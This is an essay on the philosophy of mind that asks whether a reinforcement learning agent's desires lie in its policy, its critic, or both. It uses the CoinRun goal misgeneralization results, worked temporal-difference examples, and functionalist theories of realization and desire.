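# Where a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Desires Would Lie: One Component or Several

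## Background: what desire does and what the parts of a learning agent do

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that whatever led to higher numbers becomes more likely. Agents trained this way can become skilled at pursuing things, and people then say that the agent wants to win or wants the points. Whether such descriptions are literally true is a question for the philosophy of mind. These agents have several components that do quite different jobs, so if an agent does want something, the desire must lie in one of those components or in several of them together.

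The small platform game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, makes a good test case. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The game can generate as many different levels as training requires.

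Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a version of this game in which the coin was worth 10 points and always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, getting over the obstacles as competently as before. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent also typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level and finished at the far end.

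While the coin stayed at the end, "it wants the coin", "it wants to go right" and "it wants to get to that wall" all fitted the agent's behavior perfectly, because all three led to the same spot. Once the coin moved, the first description looked wrong, though it may not be entirely wrong. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that could not see the coin would reach it by accident, and their agent did a little better, so the coin seems to have still influenced it slightly.

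One component of the agent picks the character's moves. Another estimates how well things are going, and those estimates steer the learning. The agent's desire could plausibly lie in either component, and to judge each possibility we need to know what a desire is supposed to do.

### What a desire does

The standard illustration of desire, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, or feel the urge to if she can't do it right away. She will find the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant, her mind will keep going back to it, and tea will seem like a good idea to her. Philosophers have built theories of desire on nearly every item in that list, including the last two. Three roles of desire come up most often in discussions of learning agents.

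A desire moves us to act. If Nora wants tea, she puts the kettle on, or walks to the shop if the tin is empty. The usual definition is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Without the mention of belief, a woman with a stutter would count as wanting to stutter, since she is disposed to do it. On this definition, desires work together with beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes.

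A desire also disposes us to pleasure and displeasure. Nora is pleased when it seems to her that tea is on its way and displeased when it seems that it isn't. These feelings depend on how things seem to her, so if somebody hands her a mug of coffee and she takes it for tea, she will be pleased until she tastes it.

Desire's remaining role is in learning. When we get what we want, we become more likely to repeat whatever we did just before. Suppose Nora wanders into a café by chance and the tea is excellent. Next week she may turn in at the same door without thinking about it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder made this role the center of his theory, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which is unconscious. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, puts the same idea in terms of a learning signal, saying that an agent treats something as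 a reward if representing it as having happened tends to produce a signal that changes the agent's dispositions. This role is much less a part of common sense than the other two, and nobody learns the word "desire" through it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes. It does have an obvious counterpart in a machine that learns by reward.

These effects occur together in Nora, so it is natural to suppose that a single state produces them all. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, a state must produce to be a desire.

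### Functionalism and realizers

Talk of roles comes from functionalism, a family of views in the philosophy of mind that Hilary Putnam first formulated in the 1960s. Functionalists hold that a state is a pain or a desire because of its role, meaning what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behavior it leads to. Anything that controls the flow of a liquid or gas in the right way is a valve, whether it is brass or plastic. Similarly, functionalists say, a state of a brain or a computer is a desire for tea if it has the right causes and effects. Because the material makes no difference on this view, a functionalist can take the question about the coin agent seriously.

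Philosophers call the physical or computational state that plays a role the realizer of that role. Some functionalists identify a desire with the role itself, so that having the desire is being in some state or other that plays the role. David Lewis identified it with the realizer. On his view, "pain" works like the description "the state with such-and-such causes and effects", which picks out one kind of brain state in humans and could pick out something quite different in a silicon creature. On either view, something has to play the role, and one can ask where it is and how far it extends. Philosophers distinguish the core realizer, the part one would naturally point to, from the total realizer, the whole state that suffices for the role.

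In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 33% accepted or leaned towards functionalism, against 22% for dualism and 13% for the view that mental states are brain states. Functionalism's best-known difficulty is a thought experiment by Ned Block in which the whole population of China is organized so that each person does the work of one neuron. If the pattern of causes and effects is right, a functionalist seems bound to say that the nation as a whole has mental states. Many people find that absurd, though some functionalists accept that conclusion. The dispute matters for the coin agent because somebody who sides with Block, or who thinks that desire requires consciousness, can agree with every fact about what the agent's components do and still deny that it wants anything.

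### Reward, return and the three components

The agent acts in a loop. At each time step it is in some situation, or state, written s, which for the coin agent is in practice the picture on the screen. It takes an action a, receives a reward r, and enters a new state s′. An episode is a full sequence of these steps from start to finish, which in CoinRun means one attempt at one level.

What the agent's training aims at is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

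G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever, and it makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The worked figures in the textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) use γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, when it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. If γ is 0, only the present reward counts. The discount can also be read as uncertainty, as if each step carried a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends there.

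The policy, or actor, determines how the agent acts by taking in a state and giving a probability for each available action, written π(a|s). In the coin agent, it is a neural network that turns pixels into probabilities for moves such as running and jumping.

The critic, or value function, takes in a state and outputs one number, V(s), an estimate of the return the agent will get from there on. Reward comes from the environment, while value is the agent's own forecast of future reward. In CoinRun, reward is zero on every step except the one that reaches the coin, but a state halfway along the level can have a high value because it is on the way to the coin. Value also depends on the policy. The ledge before a pit has a lower value for an agent that usually falls in than for one that usually clears the pit, although the ledge and the coin are the same for both.

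A world model predicts the next state that will follow from an action and, in many designs, the next reward. An agent that has one can simulate moves before making them. If the action role of desire involves beliefs about what leads to what, the world model is the component that most resembles a store of such beliefs. Many agents, including the coin agent, don't have one. The coin agent learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that trains a policy and a critic but no separate model of the game.

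Two of the three roles seem to have obvious counterparts in the agent. The policy moves it to act, and the critic produces the signal it learns from. Pleasure is harder to place, because nobody designed any part of this agent to feel good or bad.

### One step of learning

The learning signal is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Its logic is simple. The return from a state equals the reward on this step plus the discounted return from the next state. If the critic's forecasts are right, then, they should obey the same rule on average: V(s) should equal r + γV(s′). With the coin 15 steps away the value is 8.60, and one step further back it should be 0.99 × 8.60, or 8.51. The TD error is the amount by which a step breaks the rule:

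δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

In the gloss that *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) gives, δ describes how much better or worse a transition went than expected. The same number then drives two updates, one to the weights of the critic, w, and one to the weights of the policy, θ:

w ← w + α₁ δ ∇V(s)

θ ← θ + α₂ δ ∇ log π(a|s)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights to increase the quantity that follows it, and the step sizes α₁ and α₂ set how far to move. When things go better than forecast (δ is positive), the critic raises its forecast for the state the agent just left, and the policy makes the action the agent just took more likely in that state. When δ is negative, the critic lowers that forecast and the policy makes that action less likely.

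Suppose the coin agent is at the edge of a pit, some way from the end of the level, and for simplicity can only jump or wait. The critic's estimate for this state is 6.0. The policy gives each action a probability of 50%, and the agent happens to jump. It clears the pit and lands on a platform, where the critic's estimate is 7.0. There is no coin here, so the reward is 0. With γ at 0.99, δ = 0 + 0.99 × 7.0 − 6.0 = 0.93.

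Now the updates. Let the step size be 0.1 for the critic. Its estimate for the edge of the pit rises by 0.093, to about 6.09. Suppose the policy keeps a score for each action, both at 0 to begin with, and turns scores into probabilities with the usual formula, under which equal scores mean equal chances. With a step size of 0.4, the score for jumping goes up by 0.186 and the score for waiting goes down by the same amount. The next time the agent stands at this edge it will jump with a probability of about 59%. (Real training takes far smaller steps, and PPO works on batches of experience with estimates that often combine the TD errors of several steps. The direction of the change is the same.)

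If the agent had fallen in, the episode would have ended with no further reward, so δ would have been 0 + 0 − 6.0 = −6.0. The critic's estimate would have dropped to 5.4, and the probability of jumping would have dropped from 50% to about 8%.

The environment gave no reward for the successful jump, so the learning signal came entirely from a change in the critic's forecast. A reward that the critic fully expects produces no learning. Once the critic has learned that the state right before the coin is worth 10, taking the coin gives δ = 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and neither component changes, even though the agent has just received the only reward in the game.

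This arrangement is standard. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) treats the actor-critic division as the basis of many current algorithms, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes temporal-difference learning among the ideas behind nearly all modern algorithms.

### Training, acting and distribution shift

During training, the policy picks actions, the critic values the states they lead to, and the TD error adjusts both. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the coin agent needs only its policy to play. The policy takes in a picture and outputs action probabilities, and the character moves accordingly. Deleting the critic's output after training would not change how the agent plays.

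The critic can be switched off after training in the algorithm above, but this is not true of every design. Some agents, such as deep Q-networks, have no separate policy. They estimate a value for every available action and normally take the action with the highest one, so the part that evaluates is also the part that acts, for as long as the agent runs. An agent that plans uses its world model before each move, often together with a critic. An agent that keeps learning after its release continues to use all its parts. Descriptions of actor-critic agents sometimes blur these differences. Tan, for instance, has the critic's expected rewards feed directly into the actor's choice, so that a higher estimate immediately makes an action more likely. In the algorithm above, the critic affects behavior only through the changes it has already made to the policy. If the agent's desires are in the critic,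 a trained coin agent could therefore be running along a level while the part that contains its desires is switched off.

The difference between the parts is clearest under distribution shift, when the agent meets situations that differ from those it trained on. A new CoinRun level from the same generator as the training levels is not a distribution shift, but moving the coin away from the wall is, because no training level looked like that.

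When conditions change after training, an agent can lose its skill and get stuck or run into things. It can also keep its skill but score badly because it appears to be pursuing something other than what its trainers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call this second failure goal misgeneralization. They compare it with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

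Training can leave this gap because the learning step changes weights only when δ is nonzero, and on average δ is nonzero only when a forecast is wrong. Suppose the critic has come to value the end wall and ignore the coin. As long as the coin is always next to the wall, the critic's forecasts are right and no error corrects it. The same is true of a policy that has learned to run right. A little variety in training makes a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent was much more likely to go after the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level coped with coins placed anywhere.

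The policy and the critic may also learn different substitutes for the coin, as Langosco and colleagues report happened in their agent.

### One realizer or several

On the single-realizer view, one component of the agent realizes its desires, and the other components help form those desires or carry them out. The coin agent then wants what that component favors, whatever the rest of the agent does.

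On the distributed view, several components together realize the agent's desires by filling different parts of desire's role. For example, the policy supplies the push to act, and the critic supplies the signal for learning. What the coin agent wants then depends on all of those components and how they fit together.

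## Philosophical argument: must a functional role have one realizer?

One person could hold the single-realizer view of an agent and another the distributed view without disagreeing about any fact, because "the realizer" can mean two different things. Sydney Shoemaker distinguished the two meanings in 1981, and the usual example is pain.

### Core and total realizers

Philosophers have used the firing of C-fibers, which are thin nerve fibers, as a stand-in for whatever physical state pain turns out to be in humans. Shoemaker pointed out that this firing is at best part of that state. If you kept a C-fiber alive in a dish and stimulated it, nobody would be in pain. The firing leads to wincing and worry only because the fiber belongs to a nervous system with other active parts. C-fiber firing is therefore a core realizer of pain, and the total realizer is the whole state that is enough for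 pain.

Wilson (2001) turned this into two definitions in *Two Views of Realization*. Let H be a property, such as being in pain, and S the system whose state determines whether someone has H.

- A core realizer of H is a state of whichever part of S we would most readily pick out as crucial in causing or sustaining H.
- A total realizer of H is a state of S that includes the core and suffices for H.

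One of Wilson's examples is a blood pressure of 120 over 80. If someone asks what gives a person that reading, we point to the heart and the arteries, so a state of those parts is the core realizer. But the same heart and arteries would not produce the same reading if the person had just lost a liter of blood. The total realizer is a state of the whole circulatory system, including the blood and capillaries. It doesn't include brown hair, which isn't part of the circulatory system, or the oxygen in the air, although the person would soon have no blood pressure without it. Wilson classes the oxygen as a background condition, which must be in place for there to be a working system but is not a state of that system.

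Which part counts as the core depends partly on us. The core is by definition the part that stands out, and Wilson notes that what stands out depends on what we already know and what questions we ask. Doctors who agree about how circulation works will point to the arteries when treating clogged arteries and to the lost blood when treating an accident victim.

The same thing happens with the coin agent, whose parts stand out in answer to different questions.

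| Candidate core | Question that makes it stand out | When it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Why did the agent jump just then? | In training and afterwards |
| Critic | Why did training produce an agent that jumps at pits? | In training |
| TD error | Why did that particular jump make jumping more likely? | In training |
| World model, in agents that have one | Why did the agent take the longer route? | Whenever the agent plans |

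The total realizer depends on what we take a desire to do. If wanting the coin means both being moved to get it and learning from getting it, the total realizer consists of the policy and the critic with their present weights, the calculation of δ, and the rule that turns δ into changes to the weights, all connected as they are during training. The agent needs the policy to move and all the other parts to learn in this way. If wanting the coin means only being moved to get it, the total realizer is just the policy and its connections to the screen and the controls. I leave out pleasure because nobody knows what would count as pleasure in this agent.

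So if one person says that the agent's desire is in the critic, and another says that it is in the policy and the critic together, they may not disagree. The first could be naming the core realizer and the second the total realizer.

They may also have a real disagreement, and I think it could be about two things. One is whether the critic is part of the total realizer or only helped to bring the desire about. Wilson's framework doesn't settle this without a theory of desire. He says in a note that one's theory of pain determines which system is relevant to pain, and the same must be true of desire.

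The other concerns what the desire is for. Suppose that the critic's estimates rise toward the end wall and the policy runs right. In a level with the end wall on the left, the critic's estimates are highest on the left, but the agent runs right. The total realizer contains both components, so pointing to it doesn't tell us what the agent wants. The single-realizer view answers that one component determines what the agent wants, but this is a much stronger claim than that the component stands out. It implies that two agents with the same favored component would want the same things no matter how their other components differed. The definition of a core realizer doesn't support that.

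### The role or its occupant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) distinguishes role functionalism, the view that a desire is the role itself, from realizer functionalism, Lewis's view that a desire is the state that plays the role.

*Kim's Functionalism* (David, 1997) states the role version for pain. To be in pain is to have some property or other that tissue damage typically causes and that typically causes wincing and groaning. Philosophers call this a second-order property because it is the property of having a property of a certain kind. By analogy, to want the coin would be to have some state or other that moves the agent toward coins and makes it learn from getting them.

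The phrase "some state or other" places no limit on how far that state extends. It could be a state of one network or a joint state of two. For a role functionalist, then, it is the agent that wants the coin, and whether one component or several realize that desire is a question about its engineering. According to the Stanford entry, however, functionalists require each individual to satisfy the functional definitions uniquely, so it would be a problem if the policy and the critic each filled the whole role separately, but not if they filled it only together.

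The number of components matters more for a realizer functionalist, who identifies the desire with whatever occupies the role. If a joint state of two networks occupies it, the desire is spread over both, and removing one network removes part of the desire.

A role functionalist can say that a deep Q-network, which has no separate policy, and an actor-critic agent want the coin in the same sense, since each has some state that plays the role of wanting it. A realizer functionalist has to say that wanting in a Q-network and wanting in an actor-critic agent are different states that share a name. Lewis accepted the same result for pain.

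The main advantage of realizer functionalism is that it lets desires cause things. When the coin agent jumps, the policy's calculation fully explains the jump, so the further fact that the agent has some state playing a certain role seems to explain nothing more. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion problem. Someone who wants to say that the agent jumped because it wanted the coin therefore has a reason to identify the desire with whatever produced the jump, which in a trained actor-critic agent is the policy. Realizer functionalism allows a desire to extend over several components, but this reason for accepting it favors a single component.

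### Parts that realize a property together

It is easy to find properties that several parts realize together. No carbon atom is hard, but a diamond is, because of how its atoms bond. Ronald Endicott builds an account of realization around such cases. In the part-whole version that he sets out, properties P₁, …, Pₙ realize a property F when three things are true:

1. some object x has F;
2. the parts of x, y₁, …, yₙ, have P₁, …, Pₙ respectively;
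3. necessarily, anything whose parts have those properties has F.

For the coin agent, F is wanting the coin. One of the P's is the policy's tendency to favor moves that lead to the coin, and another is the critic's tendency to give higher estimates nearer the coin. The list of P's also has to cover how the parts connect, because a policy and a critic running on unlinked computers would not learn anything together.

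Shoemaker objected to treating the parts as realizers because he thought a realizer should be sufficient for what it realizes, and no property of one atom is sufficient for the hardness of a diamond. Endicott, in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, replies that the properties of the parts are jointly sufficient, and that the diamond's lattice structure, a property of the whole, is sufficient by itself. On his combined account, the lattice structure realizes the hardness in virtue of the properties of the atoms. Endicott treats a computer that processes an argument of the form "either this or that" the same way. The structure of its logic gates is a single property of the whole machine, which it has because of what its individual circuits do.

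If that is right, there is a second reason we need not choose between "one" and "several", because the coin agent's overall organization counts as one realizer and the properties of its components count as several. Carl Gillett, however, argues that the overall structural property is surplus. An ion channel in a neuron opens because its protein sub-units swivel when the electrical charge around them changes. Once we know that, he says, adding a further property of having such sub-units so arranged looks "almost perversely profligate". Endicott answers that the extra property is useful for comparisons, for instance between ion channels and the voltage gates that electrical engineers build. An agent's overall organization would be useful in the same way, because an actor-critic agent and a Q-network could share it.

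I think the diamond example helps the distributed view less than it might seem to. It does show that there is nothing odd about several parts realizing one property. But a single atom has nothing like hardness, whereas a policy without a critic already does much of what we expect of desire, since it keeps heading toward something and gets around obstacles. A policy is also a network with many weights, so someone who thinks desire lies wholly in the policy can accept part-whole realization and say that all the parts are inside the policy. "One component" means one box in the designer's diagram, and those boxes may not be the right units to count.

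### Imperfect occupants

A component that does only half of what desires do might still count as the desire. Lewis used a detective story to introduce a rule for such cases.

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) describes a detective who gathers everyone in the drawing room and explains that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. He says that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what he tells them. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis thought that common sense defines "belief", "desire" and "pain" similarly, as names for whatever fits a long story about how people work.

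If the detective got one detail wrong, and Y actually went to the attic at 11:37 rather than 11:17, the story is strictly true of nobody. But it would be silly to conclude that Y doesn't exist. Lewis's rule is that the names go to whoever comes nearest to fitting, provided that they come near enough and nobody else comes equally near. He never gave up the general idea. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) wrote that imperfect occupants of the role of a color would be imperfect deservers of the name but might still deserve it quite well enough. He also thought there were limits, and that it wouldn't do, for example, to say that colors exist but we can't detect them.

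Under this rule, the coin agent's policy does well on moving the agent to act but badly on learning, since the learning signal comes from elsewhere. The critic does well on learning but has no direct effect on the agent's moves. Which one comes nearer to filling the role depends on how much weight each part of the role carries. Timothy Schroeder would favor the critic, since he takes the states behind reward learning to be the common cause of desire's other effects. I suspect most people would favor the policy.

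If two components fill the role equally well, Lewis held in 1972, the name refers to nothing, so the coin agent would have no desire. In *Reduction of Mind*, he later leaned toward saying that the name is ambiguous, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two moons. On this later view, the agent with the wall on its left wants the wall in one sense and wants to run right in another. That seems to me a better description than saying it wants nothing. In the same paper, Lewis considers someone about whom it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that he loves another person, and suggests that the definite fact may be that he is in an equivocal state of mind. Perhaps some agents are in an equivocal state too.

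The policy and critic are also a candidate as a pair. The pair both moves the agent and makes it learn, so it comes nearer to filling the role than either component does alone. Lewis allowed the occupant of a role to be a state of a larger part. He imagined two calculators of the same design, each with a switch that selects which of two registers holds the carried digit. He advised against saying that register A plays the carrying role in one machine and register B in the other. In both machines, the role belongs to a state of the register that the switch selects, or equivalently to a state of a part big enough to include the switch and both registers. The case differs from this one because his registers are alternatives to each other, while the policy and critic work together. Still, it shows that he didn't require the occupant to be the smallest component.

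The detective story also gives some support to the single-realizer view. Lewis says that Plum, Peacock and Mustard "together realize" the theory, but each of them has a separate role. An agent's mind could work like this, with a world model for its beliefs and a critic for its desires. Its components would then jointly realize a mind, while only one of them realized its desires. So the distributed view requires that several components share the role of desire itself, not just that they all contribute to the agent's mental life.

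### Where would joint realization stop?

If the pair does better than either component separately, then the pair together with the update rule does better than the pair, and the whole agent does at least as well as that. The same reasoning extends beyond the agent. The agent couldn't chase coins without a processor, electricity, or a game that puts coins on the screen, and it might have learned something else if the programmers had set γ to 0.5. If every contributing cause is part of the realizer, then the power station partly realizes the coin agent's desire, and the claim that several components jointly realize a desire is trivially true of every desire.

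This is the main objection to the distributed view, and the definitions above do little to answer it. Endicott's definition requires the properties of the parts to be jointly sufficient, but a sufficient set of conditions remains sufficient when you add another. If you added the properties of a module that draws a graph of the score for the programmers, the larger set would still be sufficient.

Requiring a realizer to be sufficient for its role can also mean including more in the realizer. A property might have had different effects under different laws of nature, so Shoemaker allowed in a 2007 book that the full realizer may have to include the laws. The review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that laws are never causes or effects, so it is hard to see how something that included them could play a causal role.

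One remedy is to require that each part be necessary to the set. Endicott has suggested elsewhere that realizers are INUS conditions, meaning insufficient but necessary parts of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. This requirement excludes the graph module, because the agent wants the coin just as much without it, but it does not exclude the electricity.

On Wilson's account, the electricity is a background condition, as oxygen is for the circulatory system. He also argues that there must be a limit to what counts as background. If nearly everything did, a single neuron could be the total realizer of pain, or of the belief that trees are green, as long as we described the right surroundings for it each time. He considers this absurd, and it should worry anyone tempted to name one small component as the desire and treat the rest of the agent as context.

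Wilson says that we discover where a system ends. For example, we couldn't have made the lungs part of the digestive system by taking an interest in them. Endicott is less confident, and says that the choice between realizers and background conditions is often "interest-relative". I find Wilson more convincing about digestion than about software, because engineers drew the boundary between the agent and its training algorithm and could have drawn it elsewhere. But what affects what inside the program is still a matter of fact, and that may be all that is needed.

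Wilson also allows a realizer to extend beyond the agent. An animal's fitness depends on its environment as well as its body, so he holds that fitness has a "wide" realizer that includes something like the animal's niche. He thinks the same of beliefs and desires, because what they are about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On that view, the coin may be part of the total realizer of the agent's desire for it.

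### Testing the critic

Carl Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* offers a more practical reply from the philosophy of neuroscience. It gives a test for when something is a working component of a mechanism rather than merely near it or useful to it. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains that the test has two conditions. The thing must be a part of the whole, and it must be possible both to change what the whole does by intervening on the part and to change the part by intervening on what the whole does.

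The power station fails the test because cutting the power stops the agent from chasing coins, but setting the agent to chase coins makes no difference to the power station. The graph module fails for the opposite reason. What it draws changes with the agent's play, but altering the drawing doesn't alter the play. The processor chip passes, and it should, because the arithmetic of the policy and critic consists of the chip's switching, which is the same mechanism described in finer detail.

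The agent at the edge of the pit also shows how the critic affects the agent's behavior during training. In the earlier example, a successful jump raised the probability of jumping from 50% to about 59%. If we lower the critic's estimate for the platform on the far side from 7.0 to 5.0 and change nothing else, the same jump gives δ = 0 + 0.99 × 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.05. The score for jumping falls by 0.21, the score for waiting rises by the same amount, and the probability of jumping drops to about 40%, even though the jump still succeeds.

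Changes in the agent as a whole also change the critic. As the agent gets better at clearing pits, it gets the coin more often from their edges, and the critic's estimates for those states go up. So the critic passes the test in both directions during training.

After training, the critic no longer passes the test. If someone leaves it running, its estimates still rise and fall as the character moves through the level, but they don't affect the character's moves, so the critic is in the same position as the graph module. If the policy and the critic share a trunk, the trunk still passes and only the critic's own output layers fail. A deep Q-network's value estimates pass both during and after training, as does the critic in an agent that uses it to plan.

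This looks like a clear result for the policy, but the test has critics. Craver designed it to fit James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if an ideal intervention on the first would change the second. Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini argued in 2017 that you can't intervene separately on a whole and its part. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that within Woodward's theory the test has one of two bad results: either no part is ever a component of anything, or being a component is just a way of being a cause. *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021) rejects the charge of confusing causes with components and defends the test as an account of how experiments establish which parts belong to a mechanism.

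Whoever is right about the general theory, the question about the critic is whether it is part of the thing that wants the coin or only a cause that acts on it. A piano teacher's advice changes how her pupil plays, and his playing changes her advice, much as the policy and critic affect each other in training. Yet she isn't part of his ability to play, and only the requirement that a component be part of the whole excludes her. The critic may be like the teacher, even though it is in the same program as the policy. The timing favors this comparison. In the pit example, the altered estimate did not affect the jump the agent was making, but it changed how likely the agent was to jump the next time.

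Defenders of the critic can appeal to Lewis's view that a mental state need only typically occupy its role, so a completely paralyzed person can want things even though the wants lead to no movement. Perhaps a critic whose output is no longer used is likewise an unusual case of a kind of state that normally drives learning. But it's hard to know what "normally" means for agents that spend part of their existence in training and the rest out of it.

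Defenders of the distributed view can say instead that the realizer changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* discusses the possibility that one system realizes the same mental state in different ways at different times, as when another brain region takes over a function after an injury. Similarly, the policy and critic might realize the desire together during training, and the policy alone afterwards. The entry also notes that function after such an injury is often worse than before, which raises the question of whether it is still the same function. The same question arises for the coin agent, which runs and jumps as well as ever but no longer learns anything from taking a coin.

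Whether the trained agent has lost part of its desire depends on whether learning from a reward is part of wanting it. If it is, a defender could still say that the agent keeps the whole desire because it would learn again if somebody restarted the training, just as people don't stop wanting tea when they fall asleep. But a sleeping person wakes up with the same brain. If the programmers have deleted the critic, the agent can't resume learning from where it stopped. If they have kept the critic in a file but never load it, the defender has to say that the agent's desire lies partly in an unused file.

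## Philosophical argument: which role makes a state a desire?

To say whether the trained coin agent still has its whole desire, we need to know which effects a state must have to be a desire. Most philosophers who have a theory of this treat one effect as essential and the others as usual accompaniments of desire. Their theories concern people and animals, but we can also apply them to the coin agent. The theories do not all pick out the same component of the agent as its desire, and the same theory can pick out different components in agents of different designs.

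### Moving the agent to act

According to the most widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act in light of one's beliefs. All the coin agent's actions come from its policy, so the policy seems to be what realizes its desires.

But the definition also mentions belief, and the policy has no separate beliefs. When Nora finds out that the tin is empty, she goes to the shop instead of the kitchen. Her new belief and her unchanged desire for tea together explain the new action. The coin agent's policy goes straight from a picture to probabilities for moves. If we drop belief from the definition, the agent counts as wanting to go right, but the woman with a stutter would also count as wanting to stutter.

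Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells Warren Quinn's story of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. Radioman gets no pleasure from this and can't give any reason for it, and he doesn't seem to want the radios on. A coin agent that runs right in every level resembles him. The agent adapts its movements to get past obstacles it has never met, so it is disposed to reach a place, not just to repeat a movement. But Radioman would presumably walk around a table to get to a radio, and that wouldn't make him seem any more to want it on.

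Tan makes a similar point about habit. Phong tends to leave the refrigerator door open when he is hungry, and hours later he is annoyed to find that the milk has gone bad. He has a stable disposition to leave the door open but no desire to. This is clear partly because his annoyance conflicts with his habit. A coin agent could have a similar conflict if its critic and policy had learned different things, so that the critic's estimates fell whenever the character ran past a coin. But Phong's annoyance may get him to shut the door next time, while the critic's estimates don't change the agent's behavior once training has ended.

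The action-based theory fits a planning agent much better. Such an agent uses its world model to predict where different moves would lead, gets the critic's estimate for each of those places, and makes the moves with the best estimates. If the world model learns that the coin is now on the left, the agent goes left without any change in the critic. The world model supplies the beliefs and the critic supplies what those beliefs serve, as the definition describes. So the theory picks out the critic in a planner, the action values in a deep Q-network, and, if it picks out anything in the coin agent, the policy.

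Action-based theories have trouble with desires that no action could serve. For example, someone can want a committee to decide in her favor regardless of what she does. Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that can't move at all but feel delight at sunshine and despair at cloud. It seems natural to say they want sunshine.

An agent somewhat like a Weather Watcher is easy to build. Suppose a game awards 5 points whenever it rains on the screen, and nothing the character does affects the rain. Clouds always appear before rain, so the critic learns to give higher estimates when the sky darkens. The TD errors are unrelated to the actions that preceded them, so their effects on the policy average out and the policy learns nothing about rain. If this agent wants rain, the desire can't be in its policy.

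A defender of the action-based theory can reply that the agent at most wishes for rain, and that a wish is not a desire. Tan objects that a wish becomes a desire as soon as one discovers a way to act on it, and that only one's beliefs have changed. Whether that is true of an artificial agent depends on its design. If the programmers added a lever that made it rain, a planning agent would pull it as soon as its world model included the lever's effect. An agent like the coin agent would at first pull it only by chance, and would need many more rounds of learning to pull it regularly. Until then, the agent would act as if it had no interest in rain, even though its critic had valued dark skies all along.

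### Pleasure

On pleasure-based theories, a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. In the usual version, we are disposed to be pleased when we believe that we have what we want. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that to want something is instead to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when we imagine it, or displeasure when we imagine its absence. His example is Charlotte, who wants to watch a game of bossaball again only because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. If she found out either way, she would lose interest. So she isn't disposed to be pleased by the belief that she will see the game, although she does enjoy imagining it. Desires usually motivate us as well, but on his view that isn't part of what makes them desires.

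The coin agent fails this condition even if we ignore whether it feels anything. It has no world model, so it can't represent a coin that isn't on the screen the way Charlotte represents a game. A planning agent can represent situations it isn't in, and its critic estimates the value of each one. If any artificial agent met Smithies's condition, the world model would generate the imagined situation and the critic's estimate would be the best candidate for the pleasure. The desire would then lie in both components, even though Smithies's theory makes a single effect essential.

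Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what makes a conscious state a good or bad feeling. He observes that if touching a bruise feels bad, you stop touching it, and if a view feels good to look at, you try to see it again. In both cases the feeling picks out something present or imagined, and your response amounts to an evaluation of it. Butlin contrasts this with somebody who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning. Reaching the junction causes the turn, but turning left doesn't treat the junction as good or bad. He suggests, more tentatively, that a feeling feeds into further thinking rather than directly causing an action.

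Butlin then gives initial verdicts on three kinds of artificial state:

- **Reward signals in ordinary training.** A network processes an input and produces an output, and only then does the reward change its weights. The reward makes no difference to how the network processed that input, so the network has no feeling that evaluates it. Butlin assumes here that a feeling would have to arise while the network was processing something. He doesn't rule out feelings caused by reward in other designs, such as a network that takes its past rewards as part of its input and adjusts its next actions accordingly.
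- **AlphaGo's value network.** AlphaGo is the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its value network estimates how good possible future positions are, and those estimates make the moves that lead to good positions more likely. This is a real candidate, and it doesn't depend on reward or learning, since it happens during play.
- **The action values of a deep Q-network.** These are more like feelings of motivation than like pleasure, because they are the end result of evaluating the actions and don't feed into any further processing.

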